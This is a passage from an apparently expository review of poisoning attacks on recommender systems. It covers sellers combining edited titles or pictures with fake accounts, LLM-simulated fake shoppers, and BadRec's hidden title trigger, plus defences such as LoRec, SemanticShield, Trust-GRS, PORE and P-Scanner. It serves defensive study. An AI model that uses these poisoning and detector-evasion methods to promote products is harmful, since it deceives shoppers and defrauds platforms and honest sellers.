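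If the target is on every list, a random ranking would put it in the top 20 for about 20 percent of users. Most of the partial attacks did worse. Hao and colleagues do not report how often the target appeared in the top 20 without an attack, so some of these attacks may not have improved its ranking. They also don't say whether the random accounts they paired with the new description bought the target, as the accounts in the rival attack did.

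The sample is so small that each user counts for about one percentage point. In one test on CDs with AgentRAG, ordinary accuracy (HR@20) was 42 percent under attack, compared with 25 percent without an attack. Five fake accounts are unlikely to improve a recommender that much, so swings of this size may be partly noise. The 11-point surplus on films could easily be noise too, but the surpluses on CDs are harder to dismiss as noise.

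Broader evidence supports the claim that the combination beats the better single method. Hao and colleagues also used car products and musical instruments, for 12 pairings of dataset and recommender in total. In all 12, the combined attack beat every rival that used only edits or only fake accounts, by 3 to 39 points. On musical instruments, an attack that only edits the description reached 56 to 59 percent of users, while the combined attack reached 76 to 87 percent. The rivals used their own edits and account histories, so part of the lead may come from better design rather than from combining the methods.

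When the number of users in the CD data was raised to 500 but the number of fake accounts stayed at five, the full attack's average exposure fell to 12.4 percent, below the random level of 20 percent. When the recommender could not rewrite its notes on items, exposure dropped to between 15 and 28 percent on CDs but hardly changed on films. These notes seem to pass the attacker's text along in the CD data but to matter little in the film data.

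### Combining accounts with edited pictures

The idea of combining the two methods predates PUDA. *Manipulating Visually-aware Federated Recommender Systems and Its Countermeasures* (Yuan et al., 2023) studies federated recommenders, in which users' devices help train a shared model so that their data can stay private. A central server sends the model's public parameters to every device, including the attacker's. Fake participants can then send back false updates, which gives them more direct influence over the model than forged purchases would.

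Yuan and colleagues found that adding product pictures to such a system could defeat existing attacks of this kind. But the pictures come from outside the system, so an attacker may be able to change them. The researchers altered a picture gradually while the model was training, and report that combining this with false updates made the system easier to manipulate. This is a reason to attack both the pictures and the updates, since an unaltered picture can keep false updates from moving the item. However, their attacker sees the shared parameters, so the finding does not directly apply to an outsider with black-box access.

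VENOMREC, the attack by Guan and colleagues, uses similar reasoning but needs less access. Its fake accounts upload edited text and pictures for the target. To measure what each part adds, the researchers started with forged histories that place the unedited target next to popular items, then added the edits one at a time. The table shows the percentage of users in the clothing data whose lists had the target near the top.

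| Attack | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Forged histories | 1.4 | 26.7 |
| Histories and edited picture | 3.5 | 41.7 |
| Histories, edited picture and edited text | 7.2 | 56.2 |
| The same, with picture and text matched | 11.6 | 71.7 |

The combination clearly beats these accounts alone, by 45 percentage points in the top 20. Guan and colleagues did not test the matched edits without the forged histories, so we can't tell whether the combination beats the sum of the two effects. It does if the edits alone would reach less than 45 percent of users. The best rival that altered only text or only pictures reached 12.5 percent on this data, which suggests that the combination does beat the sum. But that rival used a different method, and it is unclear whether its edits also came with forged purchases.

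Adding parts one at a time can also mislead readers about which part matters. In the upper row of the five-user example, the two methods are equally strong, but the first one added would seem to contribute one user and the second would seem to contribute three. Part of the 45 points credited to VENOMREC's edits may likewise depend on the histories already being there.

A features-only arm is hard to define when the fake accounts supply the content. Agent4SR, from *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, and RAGAN, by Yang and colleagues, have this difficulty because their fake accounts write the reviews. Researchers could still test the content separately by inserting it into the dataset without the forged purchases or ratings. No seller could carry out this attack, but it would show how much of the effect comes from the text and images.

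The accounts-only arm should also use the same purchase histories as the full attack. In the main clothing tests by Guan and colleagues, fake accounts that bought popular items before the target put the target in the top 20 for 4.3 percent of users, and accounts with random histories did so for 13.3 percent. Accounts with VENOMREC's own histories reached 26.7 percent without any item edits. If the full attack were compared with either of the simpler ones, the gain from better histories would look like an effect of the edits.

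How much a combination can add also depends on the recommender. On toys, random accounts alone put the target in the top 20 for 6.2 percent of users, compared with 86.7 percent for VENOMREC. When Guan and colleagues repeated the test on a larger version of the same language model, random accounts alone reached 95.4 percent and VENOMREC 96.5 percent. TextFooler, which changes only the text, reached 91.8 percent. Because either method alone already reached almost every user, no combination could have matched the sum of the two, and a seller would have gained almost nothing by using both.

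## How well can platforms detect or withstand fake accounts?

If a platform finds and removes the fake accounts, a combined attack is only as effective as the edited title or picture alone. Some defences look for fake accounts so the platform can delete them. Others keep every account in the data but train the recommender to give suspicious ones less weight. Researchers usually test both kinds against attacks that predate the defence, but a real attacker could learn how the defence works and adapt.

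### What gives a fake account away

Early detectors looked for unusual rating statistics, such as an account that gives one obscure item top marks and rates unrelated items near their averages. But Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *PORE* that these detectors assume fake and real ratings follow different patterns, and an attacker can choose ratings that don't show this difference. Sites that record only clicks or purchases have no ratings to examine.

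Other detectors look for accounts that act together, since accounts working for the same seller share at least the target item and often several others. One detector, Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), treats an account as more suspicious if it shares items with other suspicious accounts. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that FAP caught 95 percent of fake accounts on MovieLens while flagging 1.6 percent of real ones. But when Zhang, Duan and colleagues set it to flag 1 percent of real users, it caught at most 1.2 percent of AlignPoison's accounts, about as many as random flagging would. AlignPoison's accounts each have only three or four items in their histories. They all share two items, but one is a bestseller, so the overlap may look like coincidence.

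Fake accounts can also stand out in the vectors that a recommender learns for its users. Tang and colleagues found that their optimised accounts chose items of nearly normal popularity and did not cluster in the vectors of WRMF, the model used to design them, but looked suspicious in those of another model, Mult-VAE. Their attack aimed only to promote items, not to avoid detection. A platform could therefore check the vectors of several models and examine accounts whose vectors are close to those of known fake accounts. A detector that measures how far an account's internal representation lies from normal ones was less effective against AlignPoison's accounts than against bandwagon accounts.

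A language model can judge whether a history makes sense as the behaviour of one person. *LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives Llama 2 the list of items in each history and asks how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It then trains a small classifier using the model's internal activations rather than its written answer, along with the recommender's own vectors for the history and some examples of bandwagon accounts. During the recommender's training, accounts that the classifier scores as more suspicious than average lose influence, and the others gain it. LoRec keeps adjusting each account's influence as the scores change, so a real customer who looks odd at first can regain influence.

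On Amazon games data, fake bandwagon accounts equal to 1 percent of users put an obscure product in the top 50 recommendations for 0.90 percent of users. The defence LoRec lowered this to 0.11 percent. For an optimised attack that its classifier had not seen in training, LoRec reduced exposure from 0.46 to 0.10 percent. A random list of 50 products would include a given target for 0.15 percent of users, so little of either attack's effect remained. A version of LoRec that relied on the language model alone left exposure at 0.24 percent for the bandwagon attack and 0.32 percent for the optimised one. The researchers report ordinary recommendation accuracy for news data, where it barely changed. They did not test attacks adapted to LoRec.

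SemanticShield, Li and colleagues' detector, saves money by sending only some accounts' histories to a language model. Two filters that need little computation first select accounts that closely resemble another account or interact with many unpopular items. A small language model then classifies each selected account as real or fake from the titles and descriptions of the items in its history. Li and colleagues trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake account than for flagging a real one.

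The detector caught 98 to 100 percent of the accounts from six attacks, but its training data included accounts from the same six. On two attacks that were new to it, it caught 97 to 100 percent. These rates are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests that each test had 60 fake accounts. Catching all 60 is still compatible with missing up to about 5 percent in the long run. The tests included no attack adapted to evade the detector, and accounts that the two low-compute filters don't flag never reach the language model.

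SemanticShield could be especially vulnerable to combined attacks because its input includes the seller's edited title. A title rewritten to resemble popular products might make a fake account's whole history look more natural. Li and colleagues did not test edited titles.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 500, or 0.05 percent, are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones. It flags 450 fake accounts and 9,995 real ones, so only about 4 percent of the flagged accounts are fake. Deleting all the flagged accounts would remove about 22 real accounts for every fake one.

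When 1 percent of accounts are fake, a much larger share of the accounts the same detector flags are fake. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones, so it is right nearly half the time it flags an account. Researchers often test detectors with fake accounts equal to 1 to 5 percent of users, but IndirectAD, the attack by Mao and colleagues, is designed to work with 0.05 percent.

The table uses the average rates that Li and colleagues measured on Amazon clothing data. The last column applies those rates to a site where 0.05 percent of accounts are fake.

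| Detector | What it looks for | Fake accounts caught (%) | Real accounts flagged (%) | Real accounts flagged per fake one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Unusual rating patterns | 26.4 | 31.7 | 2,400 |
| DGA-MFCA | Groups acting together | 65.0 | 7.7 | 235 |
| GAGE | Groups acting together | 88.9 | 6.5 | 145 |
| Llama 3 | Implausible histories | 91.6 | 2.3 | 50 |
| FAP | Suspicion spread through shared items | 76.9 | 1.8 | 46 |
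| SemanticShield | Implausible histories | 99.7 | 0.5 | 10 |

Even the best detector would flag ten real customers for each fake account. On MovieLens, where SemanticShield flagged only 0.07 percent of real users, the ratio would be between one and two real users per fake account. These estimates may be optimistic, because a smaller group of fake accounts leaves less overlap for a detector to find.

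A platform could run a second check on flagged accounts, such as asking for identification, instead of deleting them all. If that check had the same error rates as the detector in the first example and its errors were independent of the detector's, 405 fake accounts and about 100 real ones would fail both. Two detectors that look at similar evidence would tend to flag the same real accounts, so the second would clear fewer of them.

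### Accounts designed to look ordinary

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, study attacks that use few accounts, imitate normal customers and need little knowledge of the platform. Using few accounts makes detection harder because real users vastly outnumber the fake ones, and many real users have items in common by chance.

The detector STOP first corrects for rating habits and item popularity and discounts accidental overlaps. It then sets aside real users who have only weak links to possible attackers, which addresses the problem of false alarms. For example, if it removed 95 percent of real users and no fake ones, the share of fake accounts among the rest would rise from 0.05 percent to about 1 percent. STOP then separates the links between accounts into those that change over the sequence of ratings and those that stay stable, and learns a boundary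 between normal and suspicious behaviour.

Feng and colleagues report an average detection rate 12.34 percent higher than existing methods achieve, and a false-alarm rate 2.75 percent lower. If these are percentage points, the lower false-alarm rate would spare about 27,500 real customers from being wrongly flagged on a site with a million accounts. That would also mean the older methods wrongly flagged at least 2.75 percent of real users on average, which is far too many for automatic deletion. The researchers also ran STOP on unlabeled real data and found accounts with extreme ratings and contradictory review styles. These are plausible signs of fraud, but the error rate can't be measured without labels.

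Language models make it easier to create fake accounts. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* tested two detectors, one trained on labelled examples and one not, on accounts simulated by Agent4SR. Both did worse on these accounts than on those from older attacks. The test did not assess whether the written reviews could be detected as fake, so a detector that analyzes text might do better.

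Agent4SR's fake customers follow their invented tastes and do not respond to a detector. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that adapts when the platform seems to be suppressing it, and reports that the attack made representative detectors less effective. A high detection rate against a fixed attack may therefore be a poor guide to how well a platform will detect attackers who adapt.

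### Training that limits the damage

In *Trust-GRS*, Mu, Liu and colleagues look for fake accounts using the recommender's training loss, which measures how badly the model fits each user's interactions. In all nine attacks they examined, the loss fell faster for fake accounts than for real ones in the early rounds of training. They suggest this happens because the fake accounts are few and resemble one another.

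Deleting the accounts with the lowest loss left some fake accounts that continued to promote the target, and deleting more data reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 41 percent. Trust-GRS instead uses the lowest-loss accounts as a clue.

1. After five rounds of training, it selects the 0.5 percent of users with the lowest loss. In a pilot test, all of them were fake.
2. It looks for items that many of these users share, and gives each item a probability of being a target.
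3. It gives every user in the full dataset the average probability of the items they interacted with. This can expose fake accounts that were not in the original selection.
4. It trains the recommender with less weight on suspicious users and items.

The method is for graph-based recommenders such as LightGCN, in which each user's vector combines those of the items they interacted with, and each item's vector combines those of its users. Trust-GRS changes the calculation to

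eᵤ ← Σᵥ (1 − Pᵥ) eᵥ / √(nᵤ nᵥ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours v of u in the graph, Pᵥ is the probability that v is fake, and nᵤ and nᵥ are the numbers of neighbours that u and v have. A neighbour that is certainly fake contributes nothing.

Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on three datasets, with fake accounts equal to 5 percent of users and five unpopular target items. On LightGCN, the attacks mostly put targets in the top 50 for about 0.2 percent of users, which is only about 12 people on MovieLens. The Trust-GRS defense reduced this to zero in all 36 tests. Its results on four more vulnerable graph models are more impressive, because two of the strongest attacks reached between 1.8 and 9.5 percent of users there and Trust-GRS again reduced exposure to zero.

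The paper uses "black-box" to describe the defender, who sees only the interactions and has no labelled examples of fake accounts. The term does not imply that the attackers had limited access. One of the attacks, CLeaR, assumes full knowledge of the recommender, which makes the test harder in that respect.

The test is easier for the defence because it includes many fake accounts. If only 0.05 percent of users were fake, at least nine-tenths of the users selected in the first step would be real. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence weakens when this group contains too many real users. They also found that the model's loss on fake accounts falls faster when there are more of them, so a small attack would produce a weaker signal. A platform could select a smaller group, but it would have to guess how many fake accounts to expect.

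The platform also has to decide how much suspicion to act on. Trust-GRS treats any probability of fakery above a threshold as certain and any below it as zero. On MovieLens, three of the strongest attacks still worked without a threshold, but a threshold of 0.6 stopped them. A threshold of zero also stopped them but reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 31 percent. None of the 12 attacks adapted to Trust-GRS. Mu and colleagues suggest making future attacks stronger by blurring the differences between real and fake data, so they do not assume those differences will remain detectable.

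Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, look for the promoted item instead of the accounts. In the graph models they studied, most item vectors are close to combinations of a few main directions. Fake accounts connect a target to an unnaturally broad set of users, so its vector fits this pattern less well. Their defence, SIM, approximates each item's vector, zᵢ, using only the main directions, and flags the item if

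‖zᵢ − approximation of zᵢ‖ ≥ μ + γs

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of this error over all items, and γ sets how unusual an item must be. Further training then moves the flagged item away from the users it is closest to. SIM does not delete the item, since it may be innocent.

With fake accounts equal to 1 percent of users, the SIM defence worked well on two of three datasets. Against the CLeaR attack on the XSimGCL model, it reduced the target items' hit rate in the top 50 from 0.36 percent to zero on DouBan film data and from 0.15 to 0.03 percent on Gowalla. On the product-review site Epinions, the rate fell only from 1.64 to 1.44 percent. The average Epinions user has fewer than seven interactions, compared with about 280 on DouBan. Wang and colleagues suggest that separating an item from its closest users may break genuine links that are already rare in such sparse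 data. Weakness on sparse data is a serious limitation for shops, because Amazon's beauty customers average only about nine interactions. CLeaR predates SIM, so the attack was not adapted to the defence.

### A guarantee against added users

Jia and colleagues designed PORE to withstand fake accounts however the attacker adapts. They assume that the attacker knows the recommender and every real rating, and can make each fake account rate any number of items. The only limit is the number of fake accounts, e. If PORE would recommend N items to a user without an attack, at least r of them will remain on the list whatever the fake accounts do, where r depends on the user and on e.

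PORE trains many recommenders, each on a random sample of s users. Each model votes for items for the users in its sample, and every user receives the items with the most votes. The smaller dataset in the experiments has 943 users, and the main tests used samples of 200. If the attacker adds one fake account, 79 percent of samples will not contain it. With ten, only about 9 percent will contain none of them. Samples of 50 would raise that to 58 percent, but each model would have much less data to learn from.

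The proof assumes that fake accounts completely control any model whose sample contains one of them. In its simplest form, it protects a recommended item from a challenger if the item's share of the votes is larger by more than

σ = (s / n′) · C(n′, s) / C(n, s) − s / n

where n is the number of real users, n′ = n + e, and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s users from n. With one fake account, σ is 0.057. No item can have a vote share above 200/943, or 0.212, because a model votes only for users in its sample. With five fake accounts, σ is 0.48, so this simple test protects nothing. A more precise version can still protect some items, because a model with one vote cannot give it to several challengers at once.

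PORE reduces ordinary accuracy little, if at all. On the larger MovieLens dataset without an attack, the share of the ten recommended films that users had rated fell from 27.0 to 26.3 percent with one type of recommender and rose from 32.4 to 36.3 percent with another. These tests used larger samples than the main tests of the guarantee, though Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across sample sizes. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the ordinary accuracy and falls as the number of fake accounts grows. With smaller samples, the guarantee holds against more fake accounts but is weaker when there are only a few.

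PORE also requires a lot of computing, since the main experiments trained 100,000 models. On a site with 100 million users, 100,000 samples of 200 users each would leave out about four in five users, and PORE would have no recommendations for them. Larger samples would include more people but also more fake accounts. If 1 percent of accounts were fake, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 50 fake ones.

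The guarantee also offers little protection against promotion. Suppose PORE guarantees that nine of every user's ten recommendations will stay on the list during an attack. An attacker could still put the same target in the remaining place on every list, giving it an HR@10 of 100 percent. Jia and colleagues don't prove a limit on how many real users would see a promoted item, and leave that to future work.

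The proof also does not cover edited item features. It compares two tables of ratings that are identical except for the rows added by fake accounts, and editing a title adds no row. If the models read titles, the edited title is an input to all of them, including those trained only on real customers, so voting cannot dilute its effect. The proof further assumes that real users' ratings stay the same, so it would not cover attackers who take over existing accounts, as in VENOMREC.

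## What protects item features, and what would protect both?

Finding fake accounts does not undo an edited title or picture, so a platform also has to protect item features. It can look for suspicious text, clean what sellers upload, train the recommender to react less to edits, or rely on information that sellers cannot easily change.

### Looking for words that do not belong

P-Scanner, by Ning and colleagues, is a language model that checks item titles one at a time for inserted text that doesn't fit. The platform then drops any flagged item from the recommender's list of candidates. The researchers built P-Scanner to stop their own attack, BadRec, which uses fake accounts to train the recommender to favour any title containing a secret trigger.

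The platform doesn't know the trigger in advance, so a second language model invents triggers for P-Scanner to practise on.

1. A program picks either one random word fragment or a string of three to six.
2. The second model rewrites the fragments as more fluent text.
3. The program inserts this text into film titles from Netflix data and leaves some titles unaltered.
4. P-Scanner learns to distinguish the altered titles from the others.
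5. The second model learns to write more of the triggers that P-Scanner got wrong, and the cycle repeats.

The next table shows how often BadRec still succeeded, in percent. Each range covers three datasets (music, film and games) and two trigger positions. The middle column shows results for a simpler defence that paraphrases every candidate's title.

| Trigger | No defence | Every title paraphrased | P-Scanner |
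|---|---|---|---|
| Character code | 95.7–100 | 2.3–10.4 | 0–0.1 |
| The word "Ethereal" | 98.4–100 | 42.9–85.9 | 14.7–51.7 |
| Short poetic sentence | 97.8–100 | 13.5–56.4 | 0–8.5 |

The single ordinary word was the hardest trigger to catch. Training P-Scanner on the second model's triggers helped a lot. When it was trained only on random fragments, "Ethereal" at the end of a title still worked 75 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 52 percent after full training.

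P-Scanner also flags some honest titles. With no triggers present, it lowered the recommender's accuracy by an average of about 4 percentage points, from starting levels between 43 and 52 percent. A general-purpose language model without the special training lowered accuracy much more. In the tests with "Ethereal", it flagged so many honest titles that accuracy fell to between 11 and 24 percent.

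P-Scanner would probably miss a fluent rewrite like PUDA's, though nobody seems to have tested this. It looks for text that breaks the sense of a title. It might catch TextFooler's "color Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray", but every word in PUDA's version plausibly describes an eyebrow pencil. Making the scanner stricter would risk flagging legitimate product titles, many of which are strings of attributes that hardly read as sentences.

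A detector trained on promotional rewrites might do better. Wang, Gao and colleagues built one for TextSimu that made few errors, but it classified whole descriptions, while PUDA changes only a few words in a title.

### Cleaning what sellers upload

A platform can also clean titles without deciding which are suspicious. In 2024, Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to correct spelling, grammar and odd word choices in titles that their attacks had altered. On beauty products, this removed about 90 percent of the exposure gained from typos and added punctuation, but only about a third of the gain from TextFooler's synonyms. On sports goods, it reduced TextFooler's exposure only from 1.55 to 1.51 percent. Synonyms are not errors, so the language model often has nothing to correct, and the same is true of PUDA's title.

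Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that correcting titles had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but they appear to have corrected only the attacked titles, while a real platform would have to process all of them. Later tests by Ning and colleagues suggest that heavier rewriting reduces accuracy more. Paraphrasing every candidate's title lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points, about four times as much as P-Scanner did. Their recommender had trained on the original titles, so one trained on paraphrased titles might lose less.

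*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to product photographs. One neural network redraws each picture, keeping the product but removing slight pixel changes. Another compares the original with the redrawn version and flags the picture if they differ too much.

Most of their tests used attacks that worsen recommendations in general. On men's clothing without an attack, VBPR ranked the item a user had chosen in the top ten of 101 items 42.6 percent of the time. A one-step pixel attack reduced this rate to 2.9 percent, and redrawing the pictures restored it to 41.0 percent. A stronger attack, which changes the pixels in repeated small steps, reduced the rate to zero. Redrawing then restored it to only 8.9 percent, or 27.2 percent when the defence also resized and padded the pictures at random.

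The defence also worked against promotion. Liu and Larson's expert attack, which copies a bestseller's image features, raised a target's average score by 8.03 without the defence and by 0.30 with it. But Yin and colleagues report scores rather than exposure, and the two measures can rank attacks differently. In their tests, the expert attack raised scores more than the insider attack did at the larger pixel limits, but in Liu and Larson's own tests the insider attack reached many more users.

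The later short-video tests by Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that captions and stickers are a greater threat than pixel changes to platforms that process uploads heavily. A network trained to preserve what a picture shows would presumably preserve a caption too.

### Training the recommender to resist edits

Adversarial training exposes a recommender to altered items while it learns. In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) present UAT-MC, which does this for recommenders that use both pictures and text. The platform cannot know which item a seller will promote, so UAT-MC treats every item as a possible target. Each round of training has two steps:

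choose Δ to maximise L(θ, Δ) + α · cos(Γ_picture, Γ_text)

choose θ to minimise L(θ, 0) + λ · L(θ, Δ)

Here θ stands for the recommender's parameters and Δ for small changes to the items' picture and text features. L is large when the recommender ranks items wrongly. Γ_picture and Γ_text are the gradients, the directions in which changing each kind of feature raises L fastest. The weights α and λ set how much the added terms count.

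The cosine term is meant to correct what the researchers call a gradient mismatch. An attacker who wants to reach many users adds up the changes that would appeal to each of them, separately for the picture and the text. Different users can dominate the two sums. The picture might move towards what hikers like while the text moves towards what cooks like, so that the item appeals strongly to neither group. Training against this mismatched attack would leave the recommender unprepared for one in which the picture and text appeal to the same users.

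To measure the mismatch, Xian and colleagues listed the users with the most influence on each sum and divided the number of users on both lists by the number on at least one. The average ranged from 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the data and recommender. Two lists of 100 users would then share 41 to 73 names, so the groups differ but overlap considerably.

The table shows the percentage of users with an unpopular target in their top 50, averaged over 100 targets, under the strongest attack tested. The recommender MMGCN builds separate graphs for pictures and text. The last column shows how much each recommender's ordinary accuracy (recall in the top ten) fell with UAT-MC.

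| Recommender and products | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, training without coordination | Attack, UAT-MC | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR, baby | 0.667 | 4.143 | 2.451 | 1.544 | 5 |
| VBPR, sports | 0.025 | 7.279 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 13 |
| VBPR, clothing | 0.036 | 1.438 | 0.312 | 0.038 | 13 |
| MMGCN, baby | 0.622 | 3.421 | 0.516 | 0.520 | 17 |
| MMGCN, sports | 0.024 | 0.581 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 18 |
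| MMGCN, clothing | 0.014 | 9.134 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 8 |

UAT-MC stopped most of the promotion, but coordination made a clear difference in only two of the six rows. Coordination also added little to the attack. On baby products with VBPR, the attack reached 4.111 percent of users without coordination and 4.143 percent with it. The mismatch seems to matter less to attackers than it should in theory, although correcting it in training can still help.

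The attacker in these tests knows the whole model and changes the numerical features directly, which no seller can do. Wang, Cao and colleagues retested the method on edits that a video creator could make. The next table compares it with AMR, an older form of adversarial training, and with their own "strategic training", which trains the model on realistic edits. Rank changes are in percentile points. The third column shows results for words and fonts left out of the strategic training, and the fourth shows results when an honest creator printed the video's own title on its cover.

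| Training | Gain from edits | Gain from unfamiliar edits | Effect on honest creator | Change in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2 | 17.9 | −10.3 | |
| AMR | 2.4 | 18.9 | −0.9 | −36 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 19.5 | −0.6 | −13 |
| Strategic | 16.4 | 10.0 | −6.7 | −14 |

UAT-MC nearly halved the gain in the main test but gave no protection against the unfamiliar edits. This is puzzling because neither UAT-MC nor AMR trains on particular words or fonts, so the edits in the main test should have been just as new to both defenses. The two tests may differ in some other way.

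Honest creators lost less rank with a defence than without one. But under a version of strategic training that penalised only increases in score, the model learned to lower the score of every edited video, and the honest creator lost about 40 points.

### Ranking by what the seller cannot easily change

Wang, Cao and colleagues conclude that a platform should rank new videos mainly by their footage. They trained a model that used only the footage, with any text in the frames masked. Its top 100 included 17.0 percent of the new videos that users went on to watch, compared with 11.3 percent for a model that also used covers and titles. Editing the cover or title had no effect on the footage-only model, but it was much less accurate on videos that already had viewers.

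Their defence, Evidence-First Ranking, therefore uses the footage to score new videos and keeps the existing recommender for the rest. The cover and title can change a new video's footage-based score by at most a fixed amount, γ, and only if they match the footage. The defence reduced the gain from edits by 81 percent and kept the accuracy of the combined list within 4 percent of the undefended system's.

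Creators can still change the footage. When the researchers replaced half of a video with clips popular with the target audience, the footage-only model ranked it 24 percentile points higher. The researchers want the ranking to respond to real changes in content, but a dishonest creator could copy popular clips to raise a video's rank.

The idea is also harder to apply in a shop, where the seller provides both the description and the pictures. The nearest equivalent to footage might be customers' reviews and photographs, but fake accounts can post those too.

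### What would cover a combined attack?

No published defence seems to examine edited features and fake accounts together, and Zhao and colleagues did not test PUDA against any defence. P-Scanner comes closest, because BadRec, the attack it is meant to counter, uses both edited titles and fake accounts. But P-Scanner checks only the titles and does not undo what the recommender has learned from the fake accounts. Yin and colleagues list attacks on both interactions and images, and defences against them, as future work.

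Wang, Cao and colleagues assume that the creator controls no other accounts. Their defence could be weaker without that assumption, because it applies to a video only while the video counts as new. Fake accounts could supply enough views to move the video into the ordinary ranking, where its cover and title have their full effect again.

A platform could run a feature defence and an account detector side by side, but a combined attacker can use a mild version of each method. If a target scores 1.8 and needs 3.0, the attacker can add 0.6 with an edit and 0.6 with a set of fake accounts. Defences tuned to catch attacks that succeed by one method alone might miss both the edit and the accounts.

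The measures below are meant to use both signals or slow both methods down. They are proposals, apparently untested against combined attacks. The numbers in the examples are invented unless they come from a named attack.

### Linking edits to new accounts

A platform can check when a seller changed a title and how old each buyer's account is, so it could review listings where a recent edit coincides with a burst of purchases from new accounts. Such a burst should be easy to see on an obscure item. The average product in PUDA's beauty data has between six and seven interactions, so 20 forged purchases would roughly quadruple that number.

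An alarm that flags listings with both a recent edit and a burst of new buyers would also flag honest sellers. Suppose that in one week sellers edit 2,000 of a shop's 100,000 listings, and 1,000 listings attract a burst of new buyers. If edits and bursts were unrelated, about 20 listings would have both. But sellers often improve a title just before a sale or an advertising campaign. If a tenth of the edits came with a campaign that brought in new customers, the alarm would flag about 200 honest listings. Staff could review that many, but an automatic penalty would punish sellers for successful advertising.

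Timing is also a weak clue. PUDA needs the new title and the forged purchases to be in the data when the platform retrains, but they don't have to arrive in the same week. Checking for both over a longer window would catch more attacks but also flag more honest sellers.

A less intrusive way to link item and account defenses would be to keep each item's earlier title and give it, instead of the edited one, to detectors that use titles to find fake accounts, such as SemanticShield. Editing a title then could not help the accounts hide. This would barely affect honest sellers, but it would not work for new listings, which have no earlier title.

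### Slowing edits and new accounts down

A platform could show a new title to shoppers at once but keep using the old one in its recommender for a month. This would greatly slow attacks that tune a title by trial and error on the live system. TextFooler needed about 104 trials per beauty product, which would take more than eight years at one a month. With PUDA, the title is chosen on the attacker's own computer, so the delay would only postpone the attack.

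Honest sellers would also have to wait, so someone who corrects the title of a Christmas decoration in December would miss the season. New listings are harder to handle because the recommender has no older text to use. Exempting them would let an attacker list the product again as new, but including them would delay every new item by a month.

The platform could also give new accounts less weight in training. Defences such as LoRec already reduce the influence of suspicious accounts, but a rule based on age would not need a detector. In the small shop with hikers and cooks, the target's score for real hikers was

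x = 2wF / (2wF + R)

where F is the number of fake accounts, R is the number of real hikers, and w is the weight of a new account. With two of each, reducing w from 1 to 0.1 lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.17. The attacker would need ten times as many accounts to restore it, or could wait for the accounts to age. Existing accounts that an attacker takes over would keep their full weight.

Real newcomers would also count for a tenth as much in training. The platform could still use their full histories to choose what to show them, and much of the harm would therefore fall on sellers whose buyers are mostly new, such as a brand that brings its own followers to the site. The rule would achieve little on a young platform, where most accounts are new.

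### Scoring an item with each source removed

A platform could check how much an item's position depends on recent edits and new accounts by scoring the item without them. Suppose an item needs a score of 3.0 to make a user's list, and an edit adds 0.7 while new accounts add 0.8.

| | New title | Old title |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts included | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| New accounts left out | 2.5 | 1.8 |

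The item drops off the list if the platform removes either source, which would be a reason to review it. But removing one source at a time would miss an attack in which the edit and the accounts each added 1.3. The item would score 3.1 with either one removed and stay on the list both times. The platform would detect the problem only by removing both, which would lower the score to 1.8. The platform therefore needs all four scores, as in a four-arm test of an attack.

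For a recommender that trains on titles, this could mean training four models. That is far fewer than PORE's 100,000, but expensive when each is a large language model. To avoid a separate test for every item, the platform would have to remove all recent edits or all new accounts at once. An item's score would then also change because of other sellers' and customers' actions.

New items would fare worst, because their text is always recent and they have few or no older interactions. If the platform demoted everything that failed the check, new products could hardly displace established ones. It could instead show such items to a limited number of long-standing customers and see how they respond. But an attacker's items would get this exposure too. PUDA put its beauty products in the top ten for only about a dozen more users, so almost any limit high enough to give a legitimate new product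 a fair start would allow more exposure than the attack gained.
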